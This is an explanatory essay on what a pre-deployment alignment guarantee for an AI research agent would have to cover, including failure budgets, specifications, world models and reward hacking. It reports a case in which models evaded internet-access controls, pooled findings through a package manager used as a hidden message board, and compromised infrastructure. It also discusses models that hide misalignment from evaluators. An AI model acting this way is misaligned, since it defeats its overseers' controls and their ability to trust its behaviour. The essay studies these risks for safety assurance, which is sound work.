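# What a Pre-Deployment Guarantee of AI Alignment Would Have to Cover

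## What a guarantee is and why one is asked for before first use

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the outcomes people intend and avoid the ones they would not accept. The problem arises because developers now train these systems rather than writing a rule for each situation. They set up a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and train it by running an automatic procedure that gradually changes those numbers until the network's outputs score well on some objective. The resulting system does well on inputs like the training ones, but nobody can yet reliably tell from the numbers why it does well or what it will do on other inputs.

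*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. A developer that uses a new model for its own internal work has therefore deployed it, even if no customer ever uses it.

Some writers define alignment more strictly than others. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in the online *Resources for Chapter 10* of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, require only that a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than the best humans in practically every field, do useful work reliably and without a catastrophe. Anyone drafting a claim of alignment has to choose between these definitions, because a system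 could do useful work harmlessly for years without any goal people would call beneficial.

A guarantee is a claim that a named system will stay within stated limits, with its scope, tolerated probability of failure and assumptions written out. A developer might support it with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Suppose a developer has an AI research agent that runs the developer's own training jobs. The agent edits training code, starts runs on the company's computers, reads the results and picks the next experiment. A misaligned agent could leak a model, or tamper undetected with the next one, so the developer wants to know what it has to establish before it gives the agent its first real job.

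### The argument from the first critical attempt

The case for settling this before first use comes mainly from Yudkowsky, who founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The version that Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gives comes down to four steps:

1. Some AI systems will be capable enough that, if misaligned, they could do harm that nobody can undo. One of his examples is a system that gains unauthorised internet access and builds something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks.
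2. The first time anyone runs such a system, a bad enough failure leaves nobody in a position to fix it and try again.
3. Any good reason to trust the system must therefore exist before that run.
4. Such a reason has to rest on weaker systems, or on conditions in which the system could do no great damage.

Yudkowsky grants that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but he questions how much of it carries over to more capable ones. Developers cannot train a lethal system by running it, seeing whether it kills anyone and correcting it afterwards. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour surviving a large distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used in training or testing and those the system meets in use. Some problems may also stay invisible until late, and his main example is a system that behaves well in order to look aligned. In his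 hypothetical, this problem appears about midway in the order in which problems emerge as systems grow more capable, so around half of all problems first appear when systems may already be hiding things. Nobody has measured this fraction, but the worry does not depend on its exact value.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another supplement to their book. Someone deciding whether to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country might first try him as mock dictator of a town. The trial would reveal little, because Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job. Even if developers tricked an AI system into believing that it held real power, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, the result would still have to carry over to the system that matters, which differs from one weak enough to fall for the trick. A good enough theory of machine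 cognition might justify that inference, but in their view the theory itself would be getting its first real test.

Yudkowsky says he is not asking for "provable" alignment or absolute certainty, and that he would accept a powerful, useful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the problem could be solved in principle, given a century and unlimited retries, but doubts that anyone will solve it in time. He and Soares conclude that developers should stop advancing the frontier, not that they should write a better guarantee. But anyone who accepts the four steps and still intends to build the system should explain what the evidence gathered before first use would have to cover.

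Critics mostly deny that there will be only one attempt. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) expects a long sequence of models, each a little more capable than the last and deployed on longer tasks with more autonomy. Developers would then only have to generalise from the models they have already seen to the next one, he argues, not from today's chatbots to a system that could end the world. If some model tended to act covertly for its own ends, he would expect failures of growing size to surface well before one that kills everyone. For nobody to notice, model after model would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still failing at plenty of other things. Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, argues that the "one shot" claim needs a sharp jump in capability, which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* barely defends. She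 reports Yudkowsky's reply that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, and says she disagrees.

Commenters on Barak's essay did not dispute that progress might be smooth. One replied that a continuous path still runs from failures people can observe and learn from to one that kills them, so what they learn still has to generalise. Another supposed that AI systems above capability level X can reliably hide bad intentions, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then catch and study only the schemers below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. Barak's argument holds up well if X is close to Y or above it, but nobody knows where either threshold lies.

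The pace of progress matters too. Barak assumed that the length of task AI systems can handle roughly quadruples each year, which leaves some time between one level of danger and the next. If it grew tenfold each year instead, progress could still be continuous but leave developers much less time to learn from each model before the next arrives.

Barak seems right that gradual release supplies usable evidence, probably a lot of it. But before switching on each new model, its developer still has to explain why the evidence from earlier models applies. A weak explanation may be enough for a research agent that can only waste some computing time, since the developer can watch it fail and then fix it. The more damage an agent could do, the less its developer can rely on fixing it after a failure.

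### Four claims from the same clean tests

Suppose the developer tests the research agent on 10,000 trial jobs and finds no breach of its limits. People could describe this result in four ways that are easy to confuse.

The most modest claim is that nobody saw a failure. It describes only the past, and it is only as informative as the monitoring. If the monitors record file deletions but ignore outgoing network traffic, the claim would still be true even if the agent had leaked a model.

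Passing a test suite is different from having no recorded failures. A suite has a fixed list of tests and a pass mark. If the pass mark is 99%, an agent can pass a large suite with dozens of failures on record. It can also have no recorded failures and still not have passed, for example because half the tests never ran. Whoever wrote the suite also decided which dangers to test for.

"Failure is unlikely in use" is a prediction. If each job carries the same independent chance *p* of a breach, the chance of completing 10,000 jobs without a breach is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so after 10,000 clean jobs the developer can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. The true rate may be lower, but it could still be about 3 in 10,000, and an agent doing a thousand jobs a day would then breach its limits about twice a week.

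Even this much holds only if real jobs resemble the trial jobs and the agent behaves the same way in both. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, doubts that developers can count on either. The inputs to a general-purpose system are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests gives comprehensive assurance, and a system that hides its misalignment during evaluation could produce the same clean record as a safe one. Aviation regulators use a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie adopts their attitude but not a numerical target, because alignment researchers lack the base rates and well-defined failure modes that would make one meaningful.

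Finally, someone might say that failure is impossible. No amount of testing supports that claim. A proof might, but a proof covers only a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. Soares and Fallenstein recall an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that breeds and selects candidate designs, to look for a circuit that oscillates. The algorithm found one that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. That solution would not have existed in a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A proof could have correctly ruled out such a circuit in the simulation even though one was possible on the physical board.

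The useful claim is the prediction, with a number and its assumptions attached. So the agent's guarantee can open like this:

> Before the agent runs its first real job, the developer claims that a breach of the limits below is unlikely during use, not that it is impossible. Test results are evidence for this claim but do not replace it.

### Three questions to put to each part

Such a claim has several parts, and whoever judges it can ask the same things of each:

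- Can anyone state it formally, as a mathematical statement in which every term has a definition?
- Is it true of this system?
- Can an outsider check it with affordable effort?

A formal statement can have a definite answer that nobody can give. One example is the statement that White, with perfect play, can always win at chess. The rules define every term in it, and it is either true or false. The direct way to find out is to search the full tree of possible games, but Soares and Fallenstein, who use chess to explain what a precise problem statement looks like, note that building this tree is infeasible.

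Other precise statements are hard to prove for a deeper reason. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, with rules a computer could check, cannot prove its own consistency, even though the statement that it is consistent is precise and true. A mathematician can prove that statement in a stronger system, but then the stronger system's consistency is in question. Soares and Fallenstein explain that an AI system would run into the same obstacle if it tried to use formal logic to vouch for another system that reasons the same way.

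Conversely, colleagues who have worked beside the research agent for months might have good reason to believe that it does not mislead them, even though none of them could define "mislead" mathematically. Soares and Fallenstein warn against trying to fix this by writing a technical definition of deception and penalising the agent for meeting it. The agent would then have an incentive to get around the definition. A formal statement is useful only if it captures what its drafter meant.

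There is a little evidence on how often outsiders check alignment claims. Navaie reviewed ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-team study (a deliberate attempt by outsiders to make the system fail) of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%. The review also had a single reader and counted only checks that the papers cite, and an unchecked claim may still be checkable. But developers have little evidence for assuming that outsiders will check their claims unprompted.

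### The 2014 agenda and the parts of a guarantee

Much of the list of parts is older than the systems it now applies to. MIRI released Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda on 23 December 2014, in a post titled *Our new technical research agenda overview*. Soares and Fallenstein argued that when the stakes are this high, even extensive testing plus a gut feeling that the system will keep working is not enough. They wanted a formal understanding of precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why this practical system should be expected to solve it. The first part is close to the question of formal statement, and the second to the question of truth. They thought researchers could start on the first part at once but would need practical designs before they could work on the second.

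Three of their topics correspond directly to parts of a guarantee. Under "realistic world models", they asked how to describe an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Under "Vingean reflection", named after the writer Vernor Vinge, they asked how a system can reason reliably about a smarter successor whose actions it cannot predict. They called their section on goals "The Value Learning Problem" and renamed it "Value Specification" in the revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

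The agenda omits some topics that matter today. Soares and Fallenstein insisted that a system clever enough to work out its intended goals might still not pursue them. But they wrote mostly about how to design an agent, and did not treat the goals a trained network acquires as a separate topic. By 2022 this had become one of Yudkowsky's central complaints. He argued that developers have no general way to put a particular inner property into a network, or to verify that it is there. Soares and Fallenstein also left out program verification because, they said, plenty of other people were already working on it.

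A developer drafting the research agent's guarantee now would need to do roughly the following:

1. Fix the claim: which system, which harms, how often and for how long, with the sort of quantitative bound that proponents of the research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI want.
2. Write down the intended goal as a specification, precise enough to test the agent against.
3. State a claim about the agent's learned motivations, meaning whatever inside the trained network steers its choices, as distinct from the objective the developer trained it on.
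4. Bound the agent's behaviour on inputs that nobody has tested.
5. Describe the surroundings in a world model, a mathematical account of how the agent's actions affect the things the developer wants to protect.
6. Keep the claim true when the agent changes itself or helps to build a successor, which is, after all, its job.
7. Cover the periods outside ordinary use, including the training run itself, early internal trials and later updates.
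8. Find out what a verifier, the procedure that checks the agent against its specification, can and cannot decide.
9. Join the parts into one argument and look for harms that slip between them.

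## Fixing the claim: which system, which harms, how often and for how long

Before anyone can argue about whether the research agent is safe enough, the developer has to write the claim out in full. A template for it has six symbols:

> System S, working in operating domain E over period T, violates specification φ with probability at most ε, given assumptions A.

For the research agent, S is the agent itself, E is the set of conditions it works in, T might be a year, and φ contains the limits on what it may bring about. ε (epsilon) is the largest probability of failure the developer will tolerate, and A is whatever the argument takes for granted. A claim with one of these missing can sound just as reassuring and promise much less:

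- Without S, a developer could test an agent that has no internet access and then use the result to vouch for one that does.
- Without E, the claim either covers every possible condition, in which case it is almost certainly false, or covers only conditions like those of the tests, which the reader may know nothing about.
- Without T, the probability means very little. An agent with a steady 1% chance of a violation each year has about a 63% chance of at least one in a century.
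- Without φ, the developer can decide what counted as a failure after something has gone wrong.
- Without ε, one reader will take "safe" to mean never and another will take it to mean rarely.
- Without A, nobody knows what to keep an eye on. If the argument depends on the logging system and nobody wrote that down, the logs could stop working and the guarantee would stay in force.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

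*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) expresses a claim like this mathematically. Its framework combines the specification, the world model and the verifier from the developer's list, and the verifier must produce auditable evidence.

The framework needs a world model because most harms are outcomes in the world rather than outputs of the agent. A developer can find out whether the agent ever writes a command containing the word "upload" from its output alone, but whether a copy of a model ends up on an outside computer also depends on the network, the permissions and what other programs do with the agent's files. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs.

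They call a system Guaranteed Safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that meets three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by deliberating together.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of including too much.

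The third condition is demanding. Suppose the developer does not know which of five internal services can reach the internet. A cautious world model assumes that all five can. A proof that no model leaks under this assumption also holds for the real network, if the rest of the world model is accurate. But the verifier may reject an agent that would have been harmless.

An appendix to the paper gives the formal version. A policy π gives the probabilities of the agent's next action for every history of observations and actions. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It can return several because the modeller may not know which one is right. The specification φ assigns a number φ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system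 is Guaranteed Safe if the verifier's result lies in a permissible set. If φ(π, *m*) is the highest probability of a violation under the model, the permissible set runs from 0 to ε.

Most of the template has a counterpart here. S becomes π, while E and A are part of *m*. T has no symbol, so the drafter has to write the time limit into the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period also leaves less behaviour to verify.

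The framework allows the guarantee to be a sound upper bound on the probability of violations, not only a proof that they never happen. "Sound" means that, relative to the world model, the true probability is never higher than the stated bound. The guarantee can also be an estimate of such a bound that approaches the right value as the verifier gets more computing time.

This last, asymptotic form is a poor fit for a guarantee before first use. An estimate that will eventually be right may still be far off when the developer switches the agent on, and nobody can tell how far without knowing how fast it converges. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. Their definition allows asymptotic guarantees, but they write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where there is at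 least a bound on how much the verifier has not yet covered. The developer's 10,000 trial jobs would be at level 1 or 2.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports this line of research but concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Dalrymple and colleagues' closest example to the research agent is a model that allocates computing in a data centre, with a specification that covers legal caps on computing and protection against break-ins. That model only decides who gets which machines, but the research agent writes the code that runs on them, so the agent's world model would have to cover the effects of almost any program. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build such a world model. The framework is still useful for drafting, because a developer who cannot fill in *m* or φ at least learns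 which part of the claim is missing.

### The system boundary and the operating domain

The formal definition starts from a policy, so someone has to decide which system the policy belongs to. Safety engineers settle this by drawing a system boundary, a practice that Long (2026), a PhD student among the safety assurance researchers at the University of York, describes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. The designer puts the system inside the boundary, which usually means whatever the designer controls, and treats the rest as environment. If the boundary is too small, the argument leaves out some risks, and if it is too big, the designer has to address risks that he or she cannot control.

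The claim must also specify the operating domain, which engineers call the operational design domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes it as the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to function safely. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where the conditions include roads and weather. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), nobody had extended it to AI systems in general, and most audits of algorithms cover general properties without regard to where the system will operate.

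Self-driving cars show why a claim about failure rates has to specify a domain. If a car drives a million miles without the test driver having to step in, Dalrymple and colleagues write, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles in the same operating domain. "Probably" is fair but leaves considerable doubt, since a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. The inference also stops holding if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, because the car is then outside the domain in which it was tested, even on the same roads.

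A domain can include rules as well as physical conditions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a robot that could physically get through a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it at certain hours. If the robot enters during those hours, every guarantee that depends on the domain lapses.

### Long's objection

Long doubts that this method carries over to highly capable AI. He argues that it is unclear how to apply it or whether it works, because anyone who tries immediately runs into the hard scientific problems studied in agent foundations, the theoretical work on agents and their reasoning that MIRI set out in its 2014 agenda. If he is right, the developer cannot do the engineering now and leave the theory for later. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment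 in a given context, so a developer who cannot say what the system or the context is cannot make a safety case.

The boundary is hard to draw for the research agent. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 suggests that one running copy is too small a unit. During internal security evaluations, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They used an internal package manager, a tool for distributing software, as a message board to pool what they had found across runs that were supposed to be independent. They eventually compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

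Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks what the agent was in this incident. It could have been the model's weights (the adjustable numbers in its network), one running copy, a copy together with its memory and tools, or the whole cluster of copies in contact with each other. The developer would have something different to fix in each case. Autio notes that the tasks on the message board were overwhelmingly ones that no OpenAI model had solved before, so the copies were sharing most on tasks where single runs had failed. An argument that no copy could break out alone might have been correct and still not have covered what happened.

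The domain is also hard to specify. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates agents built for one domain from general-purpose agents, which can, for example, edit files, run commands and use the internet. The research agent is general-purpose. It can change the conditions that E lists by installing software or opening connections, whereas a car's decisions do not change the weather. Long notes that engineers also usually leave adversarial use out of the claim. For an agent that reads the web, that would exclude ordinary work, because anyone can publish a page with instructions meant to hijack it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* proposes deriving the domain from data alone, but records of earlier agents would cover only the conditions those agents encountered.

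A careful drafter can deal with much of this without new science. The boundary can include every copy of the agent, its tools, memory, monitors and shared storage, and every program a copy starts. For systems of this size, *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends showing first that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and then that interactions between subsystems are not likely to cause one either. The second step would cover a hidden message board, but only if someone thought of that possibility.

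The domain E can allow web pages to contain any text at all. This makes the claim much harder to establish, but the claim is still definite and covers hostile pages. The developer should also count it as a violation of φ if the agent leaves the domain by its own actions. Otherwise the guarantee would stop applying once the agent broke out of its network, and the worst failure would not breach it.

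Long's objection is strongest on enforcement. Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors that check whether the running system is still in its domain, and a backup that takes over if it is not. This should be easier for the research agent than for a car, since pausing a training job rarely endangers anyone. But the monitors have to be effective against the agent they watch, and OpenAI's controls were not. If an agent is capable enough to defeat its controls, the developer can still write E down but cannot keep the agent inside it, so the argument depends on predicting what the agent will try to do. That requires the kind of theory Long has in mind. His objection therefore seems to matter more for showing that the claim is true than for stating it. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* expresses a broader doubt that anyone can give strong assurances about a system not designed for formal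 verification, or give them in time.

### A failure budget for the research agent

Suppose all copies of the research agent together complete a million task runs a year, or about 2,700 a day. Suppose also that people will tolerate a 1% chance per year of at least one severe violation, such as leaking a model or secretly tampering with the next one. The 1% is only an illustration and not especially strict. If ten developers each ran such an agent with that risk, there would be nearly a 10% chance of a severe violation somewhere each year.

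The formula for the trial jobs works here too, if the runs are again independent. Setting (1 − *p*)^1,000,000 to 99% gives a chance per run of about 1 in 100 million, which is 1% divided by a million. The 10,000 clean trial jobs could only rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000, a limit 30,000 times too high.

The allowance per run shrinks as the number of runs grows:

| Task runs in the year | Largest chance per run that keeps the year at 1% | Chance for the year if each run stays at 1 in 100 million |
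|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | about 10% |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | about 63% |

The allowed risk per run depends on the total number of runs across all copies. Splitting the million runs among 100 copies doesn't change it, but giving each of 100 copies a million runs moves the developer to the bottom row. A longer period also lowers the allowed risk per run if it adds runs. Over five years at a million runs a year, a 1% limit for the whole period allows a risk of 1 in 500 million per run, while a 1% limit for each year adds up to almost 5%. The guarantee also has to define a run. Otherwise the developer could merge ten tasks into one run, report a tenth as many runs and appear to be allowed ten times as much risk in each.

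Dividing the 1% by the number of runs is safe even if the runs are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Shared causes still matter because every copy has the same weights. Suppose there is a 2% chance that training left the agent with a tendency to leak a model whenever some rare opening appears, and that such an opening is certain to appear this year. The yearly risk is then at least 2%, twice the budget, whether there is one copy or a hundred. Any number of clean runs without the opening would not change that figure.

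Independence matters even more when the developer relies on backups. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation: if two redundant components each fail at most once in *n* times, independently, both fail together at most once in *n*² times. If a severe violation required two independent checks to fail, and each failed on one run in 10,000, they would meet the budget exactly. But if the second check were a copy of the same model and failed on half the runs where the first one did, both would fail on one run in 20,000, or 50 times a year.

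The assumptions also use up part of the risk budget. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that has at most a small chance ε of being wrong at each of *n* steps. A policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If each task run is a step, a 1 in 100 million chance of an error per run can use up the whole 1%, even with a flawless proof. A headline figure "given A" can therefore hide a lot of risk. If the chance of a violation is 1% while the network controls work, and there is a 5% chance that they fail during the year, the overall chance could be almost 6%.

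One ε will not do for every kind of harm. A run that overshoots its computing allowance might be tolerable once a week, while a leaked model is not. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the societal risk curve, which sets a permitted yearly frequency for each size of harm, and the developer could draw up a short version with one line per kind of violation. For the severe ones, the agent's guarantee can continue like this:

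> The system is every copy of this version of the agent, with its tools, memory, monitors and shared storage, and every program that a copy starts. It works on the developer's research cluster and reads the web through a gateway that the developer controls. Web pages may contain any text, including text written to mislead the agent. The guarantee lasts for one year or one million runs across all copies, whichever ends first, where a run is one assigned task. The chance of any severe violation in that period is at most 0.5% if the listed assumptions hold, and the chance that any assumption fails is also at most 0.5%. If the agent's own actions take it outside these conditions, that is a severe violation. If the conditions change for any other reason, the developer stops the agent and renews the guarantee before restarting it.

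## Writing down the intended goal

The guarantee so far limits the chance of a severe violation, but the only such violation it defines is the agent leaving its operating domain. The specification φ has to define the rest.

The developer first has to decide what φ should track. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Even in routine work, an agent can satisfy one of these without satisfying another. Suppose a researcher tells the research agent to raise a model's score on a benchmark. The agent could follow the instruction by training the model on the test questions, which the researcher did not intend. Or it could do exactly what she intended and produce a model that she likes but that is bad for its users.

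The developer also has to make this choice before the agent runs. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) points out that nobody can observe an intention directly, so people can describe almost any bad outcome afterwards as unintended. His example is an AI system that invents the transformer, the network design behind current language models, in the year 2000. People at the time might reasonably have called the system aligned. If transformers later did severe damage, anyone judging only by consequences would have to reverse that judgment. Großmann prefers the standard of negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known when it happened.

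A drafter can specify φ in roughly five ways: an explicit reward function, a reward the agent has to learn from people, a procedure that defines the goal indirectly, a list of forbidden outcomes, or a constitution in ordinary language.

### An explicit reward function

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s. The value of a policy π is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

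> J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ], where γ lies between 0 and 1.

φ could require J(π) to reach some level. Once a world model fixes which states follow which, every term in this statement has a definition. The difficulty is choosing R. A developer who cannot write down everything that matters will write something simpler, a proxy, and hope that a policy which scores better on the proxy is also better in truth. (A trained agent may also end up pursuing something other than the reward the developer used, which is a separate problem.)

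Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this hope is justified. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

> J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If one function is the true reward and the other is the proxy, moving between these policies raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much.

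The cleaning robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Safe proxies become much rarer once a policy can involve chance. Take three things the research agent could do for a year, and a proxy that counts only improvements to the developer's model:

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Improve: run good experiments | 10 | 10 |
| Patch: fix security bugs on the cluster | 6 | 0 |
| Idle: do nothing | 0 | 0 |

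With only these three policies, the proxy is unhackable. It gives Patch and Idle the same score, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. This changes if the agent can also choose at random at the start of the year, picking Improve with probability 30% and Idle with probability 70%. This gamble has an expected value of 3 on both scales, so it scores higher than Patch on the proxy (3 to 0) but lower on the true scale (3 to 6).

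Giving Patch some credit in the proxy helps only if the developer sets its value to exactly 6, its true value. Suppose the proxy value is 5.9. A gamble with a 59.5% chance of Improve is worth 5.95 on both scales, so the proxy prefers it to Patch even though Patch is truly better. If the proxy value is 6.1, the proxy prefers Patch to a gamble worth 6.05, even though the gamble is truly better. At exactly 6, the proxy ranks every policy and every gamble as the true reward does, so it does not simplify the true reward.

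Skalse and colleagues show that a similar result holds in general. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two unhackable reward functions either rank all policies identically or include one that gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only those that almost never choose at random, doesn't avoid this result. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state.

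This is less serious for the developer than it sounds. In the example, using a proxy value of 5.9 instead of 6 can never reduce the true value by more than 0.1. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring reversals below some threshold. The definition also counts policies that would do great good but score badly on the proxy, even though training is very unlikely to produce them. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change. Even when a reversal exists, training may not lead to it. In an earlier experiment that they cite, Pan and colleagues optimised hand-built proxies and found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

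A guarantee also doesn't need φ to rank policies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe. φ works as a limit if every policy that satisfies it belongs to Π_H, the set of policies that people would find acceptable, even if φ leaves out most of what people care about. If Improve, Patch, Idle and all gambles between them are acceptable and only sabotage is not, φ can omit the value of patching bugs as long as it excludes sabotage.

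So the theorem is a good reason not to let the agent maximise a narrow reward without restriction. It gives much less reason to doubt a limit that somebody checks separately. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deployment.

### A reward learned from people

A developer who cannot write the right reward could instead have the agent treat it as unknown. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expressed this idea as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It consists of:

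- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function that depends on θ and pays both players the same amount;
- a starting distribution over states and values of θ, and a discount factor γ.

Only the human sees θ, but φ can still require a high expected reward under the true θ, because that requirement is well defined even though the robot doesn't know θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for one player. To act optimally, the robot needs only the current state and its own current probabilities for θ.

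In one example, a batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out thinking that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, takes 0.75 as its average estimate and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that expects to be taught makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 on the first turn and gains 3.2 on the second. A robot that assumes people act in their own best interest, as if no robot were there, would therefore miss part of what they are trying to tell it.

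An agent of this kind has a reason to accept correction, because a person who stops it probably knows something about θ that the agent doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) derives this incentive formally and finds that making the agent more uncertain than necessary lowers the value it can achieve.

The guarantee depends heavily on what the drafter puts into the game. If Θ contains only different trade-offs between speed and accuracy, the research agent will never learn that the staff care about secrecy, however long it watches them. The game also assumes that people have a fixed θ and know it, and the agent needs a model of how θ affects their actions.

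Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the agent cannot get this last model from observation. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and bias. The observed policy is π = p(R). Now define a reversed planner −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its opposite:

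> (−p)(R) = p(−R), and therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Suppose an engineer always keeps the developer's models on the internal servers. She may want them kept there and be good at getting what she wants. Or she may want them leaked but reliably choose the action that least serves that goal. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no further observation can show which is correct.

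When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The reversed description needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. Some absurd descriptions are simpler still. In one, the person wants nothing and has a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. In another, the person's only reward is for doing exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that any description people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to include details of how and when the person is biased.

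People do work out what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They hope a few such assumptions will be enough for a machine to do the same. One candidate, that people do better than chance at getting what they want, would rule out the reading in which the engineer wants a leak and always fails. Asking her what she wants would still require an assumption, because treating her answer as sincere already assumes something about her planner.

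A developer can still use a learned reward, but the guarantee's assumptions A must then include the one that connects behaviour to goals. Clean test results cannot confirm that assumption.

### A procedure that defines the goal

Some proposals describe a process whose result would be the goal, instead of stating the goal itself. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under this proposal, an AI system would aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be, but only to the extent that their extrapolated wishes agree. Many people find this ideal attractive, but it isn't a formula, because nobody has defined the extrapolation or said how much agreement is enough.

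Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, is an attempt to express the goal as a formula. A person receives a question as a data file, works on it for a set interval and writes an answer file. The formula identifies both files in a mathematical description of the world and specifies what the answer would have been if the question had been different. Chaining many such imagined intervals in effect lets the person think for as long as necessary before writing down the function the AI system should maximise.

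Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) infers the goal from people who already exist. The AI system would search its model of the world for agents that could have prevented it from being switched on, decide which of them are its users, and help them. To work out what a user wants, it would give more weight to goals that are simple and that a random policy would rarely serve as well as the user does. This is one answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, because nearly any random policy would serve the reversed engineer's wish for a leak better than she does, so that goal gets very little weight.

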